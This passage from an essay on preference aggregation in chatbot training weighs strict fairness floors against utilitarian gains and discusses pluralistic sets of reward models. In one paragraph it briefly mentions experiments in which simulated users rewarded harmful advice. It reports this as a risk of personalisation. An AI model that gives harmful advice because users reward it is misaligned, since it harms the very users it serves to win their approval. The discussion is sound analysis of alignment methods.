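Utilitarians will object to strict floors. In the college chatbot example, always mentioning the Pell Grant, rather than never mentioning it, makes 80% of students 1 point worse off and the other 20% 50 points better off, an average gain of 9.2 points per student. If nobody may do worse than under a coin toss, the chatbot can't mention the grant more than half the time without harming the first group, or less than half the time without harming the second. It therefore has to mention the grant exactly half the time, which gives up half of the average gain.

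Floors also protect every kind of preference, so if a resident would be miserable knowing that Dev can use the library, a strict floor for that resident could help keep Dev out. Whoever sets the floors also has a lot of power. Wojtowicz and colleagues grant this, but reply that RLHF already distributes harm between people without anyone having to state the limits, which seems a fair defence of making those limits explicit.

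### Sets of models that preserve disagreement

Unlike a town, which has to pass one budget, a chatbot can give different people different answers. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that fit several reward models instead of one. Most of these group people by demographics or by patterns in their choices, then fit a model to each group. Halpern and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't use groups. It looks for a small set of weighted models that reproduces how people split on each pair of responses. If 67% of people prefer A to B, models with about 67% of the total weight should score A higher.

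Three equally weighted models, one for each resident's ranking, would reproduce the town's cycle exactly, which no single set of scores can do.

A verifier can test such a set of models by checking whether its splits match people's splits on new pairs of responses. This doesn't require knowing people's utilities or comparing them between people. However, the models may not correspond to real groups. For example, if people split evenly on every pair drawn from three responses, two models with opposite rankings fit the data perfectly, but so do six models, one for each possible ranking. The splits also don't show how strongly anyone prefers one response to another.

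How much good the models do depends on how the developer uses them. Halpern and colleagues list four options: showing the user several answers, combining them into a consensus statement, picking the model that best matches the user's stated preference, and drawing a model at random. In the Pell Grant example, matching each student to the right model would tell only low-income students about the grant, for an average gain of 10 points over never mentioning it. Drawing a model at random would tell a fifth of students, regardless of income, for an average gain of 1.84 points.

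Matching works well here because reading about the grant affects only the reader. Matching does not protect third parties, such as someone a user wants help harassing. It can also fail the user, as in the experiments with simulated users who rewarded harmful advice. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models may narrow what people see and reinforce their existing views, and they note calls for limits on personalisation.

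Anyone who thinks some views are wrong will also object to reproducing them in proportion to their popularity. If 5% of people prefer answers that demean a minority, a faithful set gives that preference 5% of the weight. The developer can remove that preference, but doing so reopens the dispute over which preferences to exclude.
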